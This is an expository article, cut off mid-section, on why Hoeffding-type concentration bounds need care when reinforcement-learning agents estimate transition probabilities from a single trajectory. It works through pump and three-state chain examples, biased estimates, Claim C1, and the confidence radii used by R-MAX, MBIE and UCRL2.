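# Learning transition probabilities from a single trajectory: why bounds for independent samples fail in Markov decision processes, and what replaces them

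## What the agent estimates, and what Hoeffding's inequality assumes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error in an environment whose rules it does not know beforehand. A model-based agent learns the rules first. It records what followed each of its actions, estimates probabilities from these records, and then plans as if the estimates were true. The approach is old, but Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that it reaches the best possible sample efficiency when there are finitely many states and actions, whether the data come from a simulator, live interaction or an existing dataset.

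A plan based on estimated probabilities can go wrong wherever the estimates do, so the theory relies on inequalities that bound the distance between an estimated probability and the true one after a given number of observations. The best known, published by Wassily Hoeffding in 1963, assumes that the observations are independent and that their number is fixed before anyone looks at the results. An agent that learns from a single trajectory without resets cannot take either condition for granted. Often the usual bound still holds with the same constants once it is stated carefully, but occasionally it fails outright.

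### The decision process and the counts

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). A finite MDP has S states, A actions and, for each state s and action a, a fixed distribution p(·|s,a) that gives the probability p(s'|s,a) of moving to each state s'. The Markov property is the assumption that, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on anything earlier. Full definitions also include a reward for each step and often a discount factor γ below 1, which gives later rewards less weight, but estimating p requires neither.

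Take a pump that an operator inspects every morning. She finds it in one of five conditions, from 1 (as new) to 5 (broken down), and then either runs it for the day or services it. Suppose that running a pump in condition 1 leaves it the next morning in conditions 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The operator does not know these numbers. What she has is a log of eight days:

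1 run → 1 run → 2 run → 3 service → 1 run → 1 run → 1 run → 2 service → 1

Such a log, one continuous run of states and actions with no resets, is a trajectory. The state that follows a visit to a state-action pair is the successor of that visit, and the visit count N(s,a) is the number of times so far that the agent has taken action a in state s. In this log N(1, run) is 5, and the five successors are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2. The empirical model is the estimate that anyone would write down, the share of visits to (s,a) that led to s':

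p̂(s'|s,a) = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a)

where N(s,a,s') counts the visits to (s,a) with successor s'. For a pump that runs in condition 1, the operator gets 0.6 for condition 1, 0.4 for condition 2 and zero for the rest. She has never run the pump in condition 5, so for that pair the formula divides zero by zero and she has no estimate at all. Algorithms need a convention for this case. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, give an untried pair the highest value any pair could have, which draws the agent towards it.

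### Hoeffding's inequality and its proof

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent random variables, each with mean μ and each confined to an interval of width w, and let X̄ be their average. Hoeffding's inequality states that for every t > 0

P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/w²).

If we set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for t, we find that the average lies within w√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of μ with probability at least 1 − δ. For the pump, Xᵢ is 1 if the i-th successor of (1, run) is condition 1, and 0 otherwise. Then μ is the true probability 0.7, X̄ is its estimate, and w is 1. For n = 1000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.051.

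The proof is short, and both assumptions enter it at places one can point to. Write Zᵢ = Xᵢ − μ and look only at upward deviations; the downward ones behave the same way and account for the factor 2. The average exceeds μ by at least t exactly when Z₁ + … + Zₙ ≥ nt. For any λ > 0, that is the same event as exp(λ(Z₁ + … + Zₙ)) ≥ exp(λnt). The expected value of such an exponential goes by the name of exponential moment. Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative variable reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c, now gives

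P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt) · E[exp(λZ₁) × … × exp(λZₙ)].

The mean of a product of independent variables is the product of their means, so the expectation on the right splits into n separate factors E[exp(λZᵢ)]. The proof uses independence only in this step. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by exp(λ²w²/8), using only the zero mean and the width w. The right side is therefore at most exp(−λnt + nλ²w²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4t/w², where it equals exp(−2nt²/w²).

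The assumption that the sample size n is fixed is easier to miss because it is implicit in the notation. The proof treats n, the number of terms in the sum and of factors in the product, as a constant that can be taken outside the expectation. If the number of terms is random and depends on their values, the expectation no longer splits into a known number of factors, and there is no constant n to put in the exponent.

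### From one probability to a whole distribution

A planner needs the whole distribution p(·|s,a). The error in an estimate of it is usually measured by the L1 distance, the sum over successors of the absolute differences between two distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no successor in common. For the operator's five visits it is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.4. The L1 distance is popular because a bound on it directly gives a bound on planning error. Strehl and Littman compare two MDPs with the same rewards, all between 0 and 1, whose transition distributions differ by at most β in L1 distance at every state-action pair. The expected total discounted reward of a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) then differs between them by at most γβ/(1 − γ)².

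One could apply Hoeffding's inequality to each successor in turn and add up the margins. With five successors, 1000 samples and an overall failure probability of 0.01, each margin is about 0.059 and the sum about 0.29. In a 2003 technical report for Hewlett-Packard Labs, Tsachy Weissman and four colleagues gave something much better:

P(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2),

where ‖p̂ − p‖₁ is the L1 distance and p̂ comes from n independent draws. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) quotes it in this form, and explicitly for i.i.d. draws, meaning independent and identically distributed ones.

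Solving for ε gives the radius √(2(ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ))/n). For S = 5, δ = 0.01 and n = 1000, the logarithms are ln 30 ≈ 3.40 and ln 100 ≈ 4.61, so the radius is √(2(3.40 + 4.61)/1000) ≈ 0.127. This is less than half the radius obtained by bounding each successor separately with the same data.

The factor 2^S − 2 in the L1 bound counts the sets of successors on which p̂ can exceed p, which are all 2^S sets except the empty set and the full one. The L1 distance between p̂ and p is twice the largest excess of p̂ over p on any set of successors. For each set counted, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of an excess of ε/2 by exp(−2n(ε/2)²) = exp(−nε²/2). Adding these chances over all the sets (a union bound) gives the L1 bound, which therefore needs both of Hoeffding's assumptions. With only two successors, it is the same as Hoeffding's two-sided bound, as *What Are the Odds?* (2024)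 works out.

The original theorem is slightly stronger than the commonly used version. Its exponent, as restated in *Privacy with Estimation Guarantees* (2017), depends on how evenly p can be split into two parts, and the common version assumes the worst case, an even split. For the pump, the sharper exponent lowers the radius only from 0.127 to 0.123, but if one of the five successors had probability 0.99, the radius would fall to about 0.083. The agent cannot compute this exponent, though, because it does not know p. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (2018), by Mardia, Jiao, Weissman and colleagues, later tightened the bounds by a different method, most noticeably when the number of possible outcomes is large.

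With 1000 samples and δ = 0.01, the radius grows from 0.127 for 5 successors to 0.192 for 20 and 0.384 for 100. Only states that can actually come next count as successors, so knowing which transitions are impossible reduces the radius. *Online Scheduling for Throughput Maximization of Time-varying Markovian Channels with Unknown Statistics* (2026) applies the bound to wireless channels whose behaviour a scheduler learns as it goes. Each state combines a channel condition with the age of the last measurement. Taking a measurement always resets the age to 1, so the successors differ only in the channel condition, and the exponent of 2 in the bound is the number of conditions rather than the far larger number of states.

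A correct radius can still give only a weak guarantee for planning. With β = 0.127 and γ = 0.9, Strehl and Littman's comparison bounds the difference between the two values at 11.4, but with rewards of at most 1 no value can exceed 10. Reducing the guaranteed error to 1 takes roughly 130,000 samples of every state-action pair. These are worst-case figures, and a typical error is far smaller.

### A simulator that answers every query

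A generative model is a simulator that returns an independent successor for any state-action pair on request. It meets both of Hoeffding's assumptions, provided the caller picks n in advance and sticks to it. If she asks for n successors of (1, run), she gets n independent draws from p(·|1, run), and no draw affects whether the next one takes place. Sampling ten pairs 1000 times each takes 10,000 calls. If she wants all ten L1 intervals to hold together with probability 0.99, she allows each a failure probability of 0.001, and the radius rises only from 0.127 to 0.144.

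This is a strong form of access. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) compares it with weaker forms, such as a local simulator, which can restart only from states the learner has already visited, and ordinary online access, where the learner submits a policy and receives an episode that begins from a fixed starting distribution. An agent on a single trajectory has less access than any of these because it is never reset.

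Some textbook treatments assume that recorded data has the advantages of simulator data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Washington lecture by Jamieson, assumes that the number of records of each state-action pair is fixed and that the records are i.i.d. The lecture describes this as a stylized model for isolating the effect of thin coverage. The model is sensible for that purpose, but a log from an actual pump would not satisfy its assumptions.

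### What one trajectory changes

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave the first guarantees with finite bounds for learning in general MDPs by an agent that "wanders continuously in the unknown environment". Their algorithm treats a state as known after a certain number of visits. They describe the proof that this number suffices as a straightforward application of Chernoff bounds, a family of exponential bounds on sums of independent variables that includes Hoeffding's inequality. But the agent's data differ from a simulator's output in several connected ways, so this step is less simple than it looks.

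The operator does not choose the condition in which she finds the pump, so she can add a record for (1, run) only when the pump is in condition 1. In some environments, a state never recurs once left. N(1, run) after a given number of days is therefore random. It also depends on the successors she is trying to learn about, because the outcome of running the pump in condition 1 today determines whether it is in condition 1 tomorrow. Outcomes can also affect the count through her decisions. If two runs in a row end in a breakdown, she may become cautious and service the pump instead, which reduces the number of later records.

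Even a two-day log gives a biased estimate. The pump starts in condition 1, the operator runs it whenever it is in that condition, and each day it stays there with probability 0.7. With probability 0.3 it leaves on the first day, so she has one record of (1, run) and estimates the probability of staying as 0. With probability 0.49 it stays both times, and the estimate is 1. With probability 0.21 it stays once and then leaves, and the estimate is 0.5. The expected estimate is therefore 0.49 + 0.105 = 0.595, below the true value of 0.7. Two calls to a simulator would give 0.7 on average. The bias shrinks as the log grows, but no such bias can arise from a fixed number of independent draws.

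The Markov property does not make the recorded successors of a state-action pair an independent sample. It gives the distribution of the next state conditional on everything before it. For example, when the pump is in condition 1 and the operator runs it, the chance of staying is 0.7, whatever happened earlier. Strehl and Littman raise this point and then warn of "a subtle way in which the samples may not be independent". Each successor is a fresh draw at the time of the visit, but a finished log contains a second record of (1, run) only if earlier successors made a second visit possible. Knowing how many records the log holds therefore changes the probabilities of what the early ones contain.

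Published proofs often pass quickly over this gap. For instance, *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) writes the L1 bound with the current visit count in place of n and conditions on everything the agent has seen so far. Given that history, the count and the estimate are both known, so none of the randomness that the inequality describes is left. The paper then adds up failure probabilities over all time steps, but this does not solve the problem, because the count is also random at any single time step. The result is not threatened, because the radius in that proof is wide enough to allow a separate bound for every value the count could take.

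Repairing such arguments properly requires three terms. The history at time t is everything observed up to then, including states, actions and any rewards. A stopping time is a random time that can be recognised from the history alone when it arrives. The day of the pump's fifth run in condition 1 is a stopping time because the operator knows it when it comes, but the pump's last day in condition 1 is not, because recognising it would require knowledge of the future. A martingale difference sequence is a sequence of random terms, each with expected value zero given the history before it. The terms may depend on one another in other ways. For example, the range of values a term can take may depend on what has already happened.

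The errors in the empirical model produce such a sequence. Fix a pair (s,a) and a successor s'. At every step at which the agent takes action a in state s, let the term be 1 − p(s'|s,a) if s' follows and −p(s'|s,a) if it does not; at all other steps let it be 0. Given the history, including the action just taken, each term has mean zero, and this is precisely what the Markov property supplies. Over T steps the terms add up to

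N(s,a) · (p̂(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,a)),

the estimation error multiplied by the visit count. In the two-day log the pump stays in condition 1 an expected 1.19 times out of an expected 1.7 visits, and 0.7 × 1.7 is 1.19, so the sum has mean zero exactly. The bias in the estimate comes entirely from dividing by a random N.

The sum has a fixed number of terms, one for each step, so Azuma's inequality applies to it. This inequality extends Hoeffding's by replacing independence with the martingale difference property. In Strehl and Littman's version, the sum of T terms, each of absolute value at most 1, exceeds x with probability at most exp(−x²/(2T)). This bound holds whatever the count N turns out to be, so dividing the sum by N afterwards is valid. But the resulting margin is wide when the pair is rare. Over 10,000 steps that include 1000 visits, the margin for one probability at δ = 0.01 is about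 0.33, against 0.051 for 1000 independent draws, because T includes every step, not only the visits.

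## A three-state chain in which the number of visits reveals the outcomes

The two-day pump log gave an estimate that was too low by about a tenth on average. In an appendix to their 2008 paper, Strehl and Littman describe a chain in which the same mechanism has a much larger effect. The chain has three states and a single action. State 1 always leads to state 2. State 2 leads to state 1 or state 3, each with probability 1/2. State 3 leads only to itself. The chain could represent a machine that is idle in state 1, under load in state 2 and permanently broken in state 3. The quantity to estimate is p(1|2), the probability that the machine gets through a period of load without breaking down. Its true value is 1/2.

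Suppose that the run starts in state 1 and goes on until the machine has broken down. The last visit to state 2 led to state 3. Every earlier visit must have led back to state 1, because otherwise there would have been no later one. A log with N visits to state 2 therefore holds N − 1 successors equal to 1, followed by a single 3, and the estimate is

p̂(1|2) = (N − 1)/N.

The machine survives N − 1 times and then fails, so N alone determines all the successors in order. If N is 4, for example, the machine survived three times and failed on the fourth. Survival and failure each have probability 1/2, so the probability of N visits is 2^−N.

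| Visits to state 2 | Probability | Estimate of p(1\|2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.75 |
| 5 or more | 0.0625 | 0.8 or more |

Half of all runs give an estimate of 0, and only a quarter give the right value. The mean estimate is 1 minus the mean of 1/N, and the mean of 1/N is the sum of 1/(n·2^n) over n ≥ 1. This sum equals ln 2, because the series x + x²/2 + x³/3 + … equals −ln(1 − x) and here x = 1/2. The mean estimate is therefore 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307.

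A longer log reduces the bias for the pump, but not for this chain, because a run contains two visits to state 2 on average whether it lasts a hundred steps or a million. A better formula would not help much either. In *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains*, Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2025) prove that if a run does not keep returning to a state-action pair, no estimator of that pair's transition probabilities obeys a central limit theorem, which is what justifies the usual normal-distribution margins of error.

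As with the pump, the raw counts are not biased. The expected number of survivals is 1 and the expected number of visits is 2, which is the right proportion. With logs from a thousand such machines, an analyst gets about 0.307 by averaging the thousand separate estimates and about 0.5 by dividing total survivals by total visits.

### Ten visits

Refusing to estimate from fewer than ten records, and then using the first ten, makes matters worse in this chain. A tenth visit to state 2 happens only if the chain survives the first nine, so the first nine successors are all 1. The tenth successor is still a fair coin toss, so the estimate is 0.9 or 1.0 with equal probability.

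For ten independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of an error of 0.4 or more by 2 exp(−2 × 10 × 0.4²) = 2 exp(−3.2), or about 0.082. Given that ten visits have taken place, the true chance is 1, so the bound is false for logs with ten visits. Requiring more visits does not fix this, because after a hundred visits the estimate is 0.99 or 1.

But a machine makes ten visits with probability only 2^−9, or 1 in 512, so about 1000 out of 512,000 machines would reach ten visits. An analyst who discards the rest sees only estimates that are wrong by 0.4 or 0.5. As a share of all the machines, though, these bad ten-visit estimates make up 0.2%, which is below the 8.2% upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality.

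The same pattern holds for visit counts other than ten. After m visits the error is at least 1/2 − 1/m, and Hoeffding's bound on the probability of an error that large is 2 exp(−m/2 + 2 − 2/m). For large m, each further visit multiplies this bound by about 0.61 but multiplies the probability of getting that far by 0.5, so the bad logs become rare faster than the bound requires.

### Why no list of successors becomes more likely

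Strehl and Littman prove that this holds in every MDP and for every way of choosing actions. Their Claim C1 concerns a fixed state-action pair (s,a) and a fixed list of m successors y₁, …, yₘ. (They include the rewards as well, which changes nothing in the argument.) It states that

P(the agent visits (s,a) at least m times, and the first m successors are y₁, …, yₘ in that order) ≤ p(y₁|s,a) × … × p(yₘ|s,a).

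The right-hand side is the chance of getting the same list from m calls to a generative model.

For the proof, let W(i) be the event that at least i visits to (s,a) take place. Let Z(i) be the event that at least i visits take place and their first i successors match the first i entries of the list. Since Z(m) can happen only if Z(m − 1) has happened, and so on down to Z(1), the probability of the whole list is a product:

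P(Z(m)) = P(Z(1)) × P(Z(2) | Z(1)) × … × P(Z(m) | Z(m − 1)).

If one of the events after a bar has probability zero, then the list itself has probability zero and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, take the i-th factor. For Z(i) to follow Z(i − 1), the agent must visit the pair again, and the successor of that visit must then be yᵢ. So

P(Z(i) | Z(i − 1)) = P(W(i) | Z(i − 1)) × P(the i-th successor is yᵢ | W(i) and Z(i − 1)).

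At the i-th visit, the history determines whether W(i) and Z(i − 1) have happened. By the Markov property, the next state has distribution p(·|s,a) given that history, so the last term is p(yᵢ|s,a). The term before it is the probability that another visit happens, which is at most 1. Each factor is therefore at most p(yᵢ|s,a), and multiplying the m factors gives the claim.

The dropped terms account for the entire difference between a trajectory and a simulator. In the three-state chain, the chance of another visit to state 2 is 1 if the latest successor was 1, and 0 if it was 3. A simulator returns each of the 1024 possible lists of ten successors with probability 1/1024. On the trajectory, 1022 of these lists are impossible. The other two, ten 1s and nine 1s followed by a 3, still have probability 1/1024 each. Their probabilities rise only when we condition on ten visits, which multiplies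 each by 512 to give 1/2.

To get from lists to errors, add up the claim over every list whose estimate misses the true value by at least ε:

For any fixed m, the probability that the chain visits a state at least m times and the estimate from the first m visits is off by ε or more is at most the probability that an estimate from m independent draws is off by ε or more.

With m = 10 and ε = 0.4, the left side is 2/1024, about 0.002. The right side is 22/1024, about 0.021, because 22 of the 1024 lists have at most one 1 or at least nine. Hoeffding's bound of 0.082 is larger than both. Any other upper bound for independent draws also carries over with the same constants, including the L1 bound for a whole distribution. Kearns and Singh skipped this argument when they called their use of Chernoff bounds on a single trajectory straightforward, but their step was sound.

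### Drawing the successors in advance

Another proof shows more directly why this fact holds. It uses the pre-drawn samples construction, in which an infinite i.i.d. list of successors is drawn from p(·|s,a) for each state-action pair before the run begins. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, it reads the next unused entry on the list for (s,a) and moves to that state.

For the machine, the list for state 2 might begin 1, 1, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1. The run uses the first three entries, then moves to state 3 and never uses the fourth. The later entries still exist, and the full list is equivalent to a simulator's output. A log can have ten visits and a bad estimate only if the first ten entries on the list are unrepresentative. The first event is therefore contained in the second, so its probability cannot be larger. This containment argument replaces the product of conditional probabilities.

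This works only if a run made in this way has the same distribution as a real one. Su and colleagues prove that it does, even when the agent chooses its actions based on everything it has seen, so that the entries it reads early on affect which lists it reads later. The proof is by induction on time. Suppose the two kinds of run have the same distribution up to some moment. The history then determines which entry the agent reads next. Nothing has yet depended on that entry, so it has distribution p(·|s,a), just as the real next state does. The agent's next action depends on the history in the same way in both cases, so the distributions also agree one step later. The proof requires only that there are finitely many states and actions, and it holds for any transition probabilities and any agent behavior. Su and colleagues do not know whether an equivalent scheme exists for continuous states.

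So far the number m was fixed, and the estimate used the first m records. In practice an analyst uses all the available records, and their number is random. *Markov Metrical Task Systems* (Coester and Tudose, 2026) deals with this in a problem where a server moves between locations to meet requests that a Markov chain generates. Part of the analysis assumes an oracle that picks each state with probability equal to its long-run visit frequency and returns one independent successor. The number of records for a given state is still random, but it is independent of the outcomes because a successor has no influence on which state the oracle picks next. The proof can therefore condition on the complete list of states and apply Hoeffding's inequality as though the counts had been fixed.

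On a trajectory the same move fails, since each state on the list is the successor of the one before it. Coester and Tudose therefore use the pre-drawn lists and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the first entry, to the first two entries, to the first three, and so on up to the length of the run. They divide the tolerated failure probability among all these statements. Since they then hold together, one of them is about the actual number of visits, whatever it turned out to be, and no conditioning on that number takes place. For a single probability and a run of T steps, this gives the margin

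√(ln(2T/δ)/(2N)),

where N is the actual visit count. The only price is the factor T inside the logarithm. For a pair with 1000 visits in 10,000 steps and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.085, against 0.051 for a thousand simulator calls and 0.33 from Azuma's inequality. In the final results of Coester and Tudose the price is small as well. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of observations they need from a trajectory is the number they need from an oracle plus a term proportional to the mixing time, the number of steps after which a chain has nearly forgotten where it started.

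Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, avoid even the logarithm by fixing a cap M on the number of visits they count. For each i up to M, they multiply the error of the i-th successor by 1 if the i-th visit happens before a deadline and by 0 otherwise. The history determines this multiplier before the successor is drawn, so every term still has mean zero given the past. The exponential moment of the sum is then no larger than it would be for M independent draws, which is all that Hoeffding's proof requires. This improves on the Azuma bound because it counts visits rather than steps. With M = 1000, if the pair reaches 1000 visits by the deadline, the estimate from those successors has the same margin of 0.051 as one from the simulator. If the pair has fewer visits, the result bounds the sum of the errors divided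 by M, which gives little information about an estimate from only a few visits.

### Which statements survive

All of these arguments give upper bounds on the probability that both enough visits took place and the estimate was bad. For the machine, this means that with probability at least 0.918, either state 2 had fewer than ten visits or the estimate from the first ten was within 0.4 of the truth. This statement is correct, but state 2 nearly always has fewer than ten visits.

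That is enough for many learning algorithms. R-MAX, a model-based algorithm, assumes that a state-action pair is as rewarding as possible until it has a set number of visits, and only then uses the estimated probabilities. A bad estimate can therefore mislead R-MAX only if a pair reaches that number with a misleading record, which Claim C1 makes unlikely. A pair that never reaches it needs no accurate estimate, so a guarantee is possible for a single run without resets. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, show that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, R-MAX acts more than ε worse than optimally on at most on the order of S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) steps. They evaluate the policy from the agent's current state at each step, so ignorance about a state that the agent can no longer reach does not add to this count.

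The algorithm in Strehl and Littman's paper gives each pair a bonus for uncertainty instead of a threshold. Its estimates matter after every visit, so the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality separately for each number of visits up to a cap and adds up the failure probabilities. The bound in *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths* (2025) also has the required form. It limits the probability that one component of the estimation error is at least ε while the visit count lies between two set values. The exponent involves the ratio of these values, so a narrower range gives a stronger bound.

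Conditioning on a log having reached m visits can multiply the probability of an event by at most one over the probability of reaching m visits. If a log has a 99% chance of reaching ten visits, Hoeffding's bound of 0.082 rises by only about one percent of its value. In the three-state chain, where that chance is 1 in 512, the bound becomes 0.082 × 512, or about 42, which is worthless as a bound on a probability. The same problem can arise when analysts report estimates only for pairs with at least ten records. This filter is harmless where nearly every log passes it, but where few do, it may select the misleading ones.

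The arguments also do not imply that the estimate is unbiased, since all of them are compatible with a mean of 0.307. They cannot show that a good estimate is likely either. Ten simulator calls give an error below 0.4 with probability at least 0.918, whereas the probability that the machine's log contains ten visits and gives an error below 0.4 is zero.

### States that the run is sure to visit again

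The three-state chain is a counterexample to a remark often found in textbooks and lecture notes, that the Markov property makes the successors recorded at visits to a state-action pair i.i.d. The chain has the Markov property, but the proof of Claim C1 uses it only for the probability of the right successor once a visit has happened, and the property does not determine whether the visit happens.

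If further visits are certain, nothing is lost when we drop those terms from the product, because they all equal 1. The inequality in Claim C1 is then an equality, and the first m successors have the same joint distribution as m independent draws. A recurrent state, meaning one to which the process returns with probability one, meets this condition under a fixed policy, provided that the run reaches it in the first place. (An agent that changes its behaviour in response to the data can break the condition even there, by ceasing to take the action.)

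Lee and colleagues state this as a known fact and derive it from the strong Markov property, which is the Markov property applied at a stopping time instead of a fixed time. Here the stopping time is the time of the i-th visit, which is finite with probability one for a recurrent state. Given everything up to that time, including all the earlier successors, the next state has distribution p(·|s,a). The fact as printed is too broad, because it covers every state of a chain with a single recurrent class, meaning one set of recurrent states that can all reach one another. The machine's chain has exactly one such class, consisting of state 3 alone, yet the fact fails for state 2. The slip does not affect their results, because their method first identifies the recurrent states and then samples only those.

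The fact extends from the successors to whole blocks of the run. If a chain can get from every state to every other, its returns to the starting state divide the run into i.i.d. blocks, a standard decomposition that *Optimal Best Markovian Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2019) uses in a proof about sampling from several chains. Each block includes everything between one visit and the next, beginning with the successor. Within a block, however, the successor and the block's length may be closely related, so even a recurrent state can give a biased estimate.

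If the machine is repairable, so that state 3 leads back to state 1, then state 2 is recurrent. The machine returns to state 2 two steps after a survival and three steps after a breakdown. In a log of five steps that begins at a visit to state 2, there is time for a third visit if the first two successors are both 1, and otherwise there are only two visits. If a log has three visits, the machine must therefore have survived the first two, as in the original chain. A quarter of all logs have three visits, and their average estimate is 0.833. The remaining logs have an average estimate of 0.333, so the overall mean is 0.458 instead of 0.5.

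The first two successors are always in the log, and the estimate from those two alone averages exactly 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality applies to them without any correction. The records form an i.i.d. sample if the analyst fixes their number beforehand and waits for them, but not if the analyst fixes the length of the log and uses every record in it. In the second case, the margin with the factor T in the logarithm is still valid. For long logs, Su and colleagues show that the estimation error, multiplied by the square root of the visit count, approaches a normal distribution. Their result allows the expected wait for the next visit to grow as visits accumulate, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of visits and distant events have a weak enough influence on the process.

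## An agent that chooses when to stop sampling an action

In the three-state chain, the environment limits the data when the machine breaks down for good. An agent can also limit its own data by giving up an action that has gone badly, even where it could return to every state as often as it liked.

Suppose an action succeeds with probability 1/2, and the agent tries it a second time only if the first attempt succeeds. With probability 1/2 the first attempt fails, and the estimated success rate stays at 0. With probability 1/4 both attempts succeed, and the estimate is 1. With probability 1/4 a success is followed by a failure, and the estimate is 0.5. The mean estimate is therefore 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as for the two-day pump log, with 0.5 in place of 0.7, but here only the agent's decision prevents a second attempt.

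### Which way the estimate leans

Write μ for the true success rate, N for the number of attempts and μ̂ for the estimate, so that μ̂N is the number of successes. As long as the agent decides on each attempt from the history alone, the expected number of successes is μ times the expected number of attempts. This is Wald's identity, and in the toy case it reads 0.75 = 0.5 × 1.5. The covariance of μ̂ and N is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, which is μE[N] − E[μ̂]E[N]. Dividing by E[N] gives

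E[μ̂] − μ = −Cov(μ̂, N) / E[N].

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove this for multi-armed bandits, decision problems with several actions and no changing state. The result holds for any rule that picks actions and any stopping time, provided that the expected number of samples is finite. In the toy case the covariance is 0.1875, and dividing it by the expected number of samples, 1.5, and changing the sign gives the bias of −0.125.

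The direction of the bias depends on the sampling rule. If an agent samples more after good results, μ̂ and N rise together, so its estimates are too low on average. If it instead repeats the action only after a failure, the mean estimate is 0.625 rather than 0.375. Shin and colleagues also consider an analyst who samples until the first success. The estimate is then 1/N, with mean μ ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ). For μ = 1/2 this is 0.693, which equals 1 − 0.307 because the three-state chain is the same case with a breakdown counted as the success.

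The excess is largest, about 0.216, when μ is near 0.31. This agrees with Karabag and Topcu (2023), who find in *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* a bias of up to 0.22 when a single run passes through a state that it eventually leaves for good. They attribute the bias to differences in how likely the state's successors are to lead back to it.

Learning algorithms usually favour actions that have done well, which biases their estimates downwards. If an action starts with a lucky streak, the agent keeps taking it and its average falls back towards the true value. If it starts with an unlucky streak, the agent switches to other actions and the low average goes uncorrected. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) gives this explanation and proves the effect for a class of bandit algorithms. Shin and colleagues consider its title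 misleading for practitioners, because the theorem covers only a single action chosen in advance and evaluated at a fixed time. Stopping an experiment once an action looks good pushes its average up, and so does reporting on whichever action came out best. Shin and colleagues prove that the net bias is positive for one standard algorithm, lil'UCB.

An estimator that uses only the first sample of each state-action pair is unbiased, as Karabag and Topcu note, but it discards nearly all the data. Guarantees for learning agents generally leave the bias in place and bound the total error for whatever number of samples the agent ends up with.

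### An interval that the agent checks after every sample

An agent may recompute its Hoeffding interval after each sample and act on it each time. At δ = 0.01, each interval has at most a 0.01 chance of missing the true transition probability, but the inequality does not bound the chance that at least one interval misses, which is 1 if sampling never ends.

For a fair coin, the interval at δ = 0.01 extends 3.26 standard deviations of the average to either side. The average is nearly normal for large n, so the interval excludes the true probability of heads about 0.11% of the time. This rate does not shrink as n grows, so the chance that the interval excludes the true value at infinitely many sample sizes is at least 0.0011. Whether it does so infinitely often cannot depend on any finite number of tosses, so by Kolmogorov's zero–one law the chance is either 0 or 1, and it must therefore be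 1.

By the law of the iterated logarithm, which Khinchin proved for coin tosses in 1924, the largest deviations of the average, measured in standard deviations, grow like √(2 ln ln n). This growth is so slow that the curve reaches 3.26 only at n = e²⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁸⁷. The risk builds up much earlier, though, because every new stretch of data is another chance for the interval to exclude the true value, and an agent can turn a brief exclusion into a lasting one. If it drops an action as soon as the upper end of the interval falls below what another action offers, it can stop collecting data just when the interval is wrong, although the average would have recovered with further samples.

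In the pre-drawn samples construction, the agent decides only how many entries of a state-action pair's list it reads, so a confidence interval is valid if it holds simultaneously at every number of entries at which the agent might stop.

### Using only the first m samples

The simplest way to meet this condition is to allow only one stopping point. R-MAX does this by estimating a state-action pair's transition probabilities once, at the m-th visit, and never revising them. By Claim C1, the L1 radius is then the same as with a simulator, namely 0.127 for 5 successors, m = 1000 and δ = 0.01.

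Strehl and Littman's algorithm, Model-based Interval Estimation (MBIE), has the same cap but uses its estimates from the first visit on. The original version has no bonus for uncertainty. It surrounds each estimate with all the distributions within a certain L1 distance and plans as if the most favourable of them were true. With an equal share of the failure probability for every count up to m, that distance is

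√(2(ln(2^S − 2) + ln(m/δ))/n),

which is 0.173 at the last count. The length of the run does not appear in it. An agent may live for a million steps or a billion, and the radius for a given count stays the same.

Capping the number of samples at m wastes data. Under R-MAX with m = 1000, a state-action pair with a million visits still has a radius of 0.127, when all the data would support a radius below 0.01. If m is large, however, many pairs may never reach it. Karabag and Topcu object to the approach for both reasons. The cap suits an agent that knows in advance how accurate its model has to be, as in the usual analyses of R-MAX and MBIE, where the allowed loss determines the required accuracy.

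### A share of the failure probability for every count

UCRL2 (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) has no cap. It works in epochs and follows one policy throughout each. An epoch ends when the visit count of some state-action pair has doubled since the epoch began. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) uses the same rule for an agent that must respect limits on its costs. Epochs therefore begin at times that depend on the data, and the count N(s,a) at the start of an epoch can be anything from 0 to the number of steps so far.

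At time t, UCRL2 therefore allows for all of these counts. The proof chooses the radius for n samples so that the L1 bound fails with probability at most δ/(20SAt⁷). There are fewer than t possible counts and SA pairs, so adding up the failures gives at most δ/(20t⁶). The radius that achieves this is

√(2 ln(2^S · 20SAt⁷/δ)/n),

which the algorithm rounds up to the tidier

√(14S ln(2At/δ)/n).

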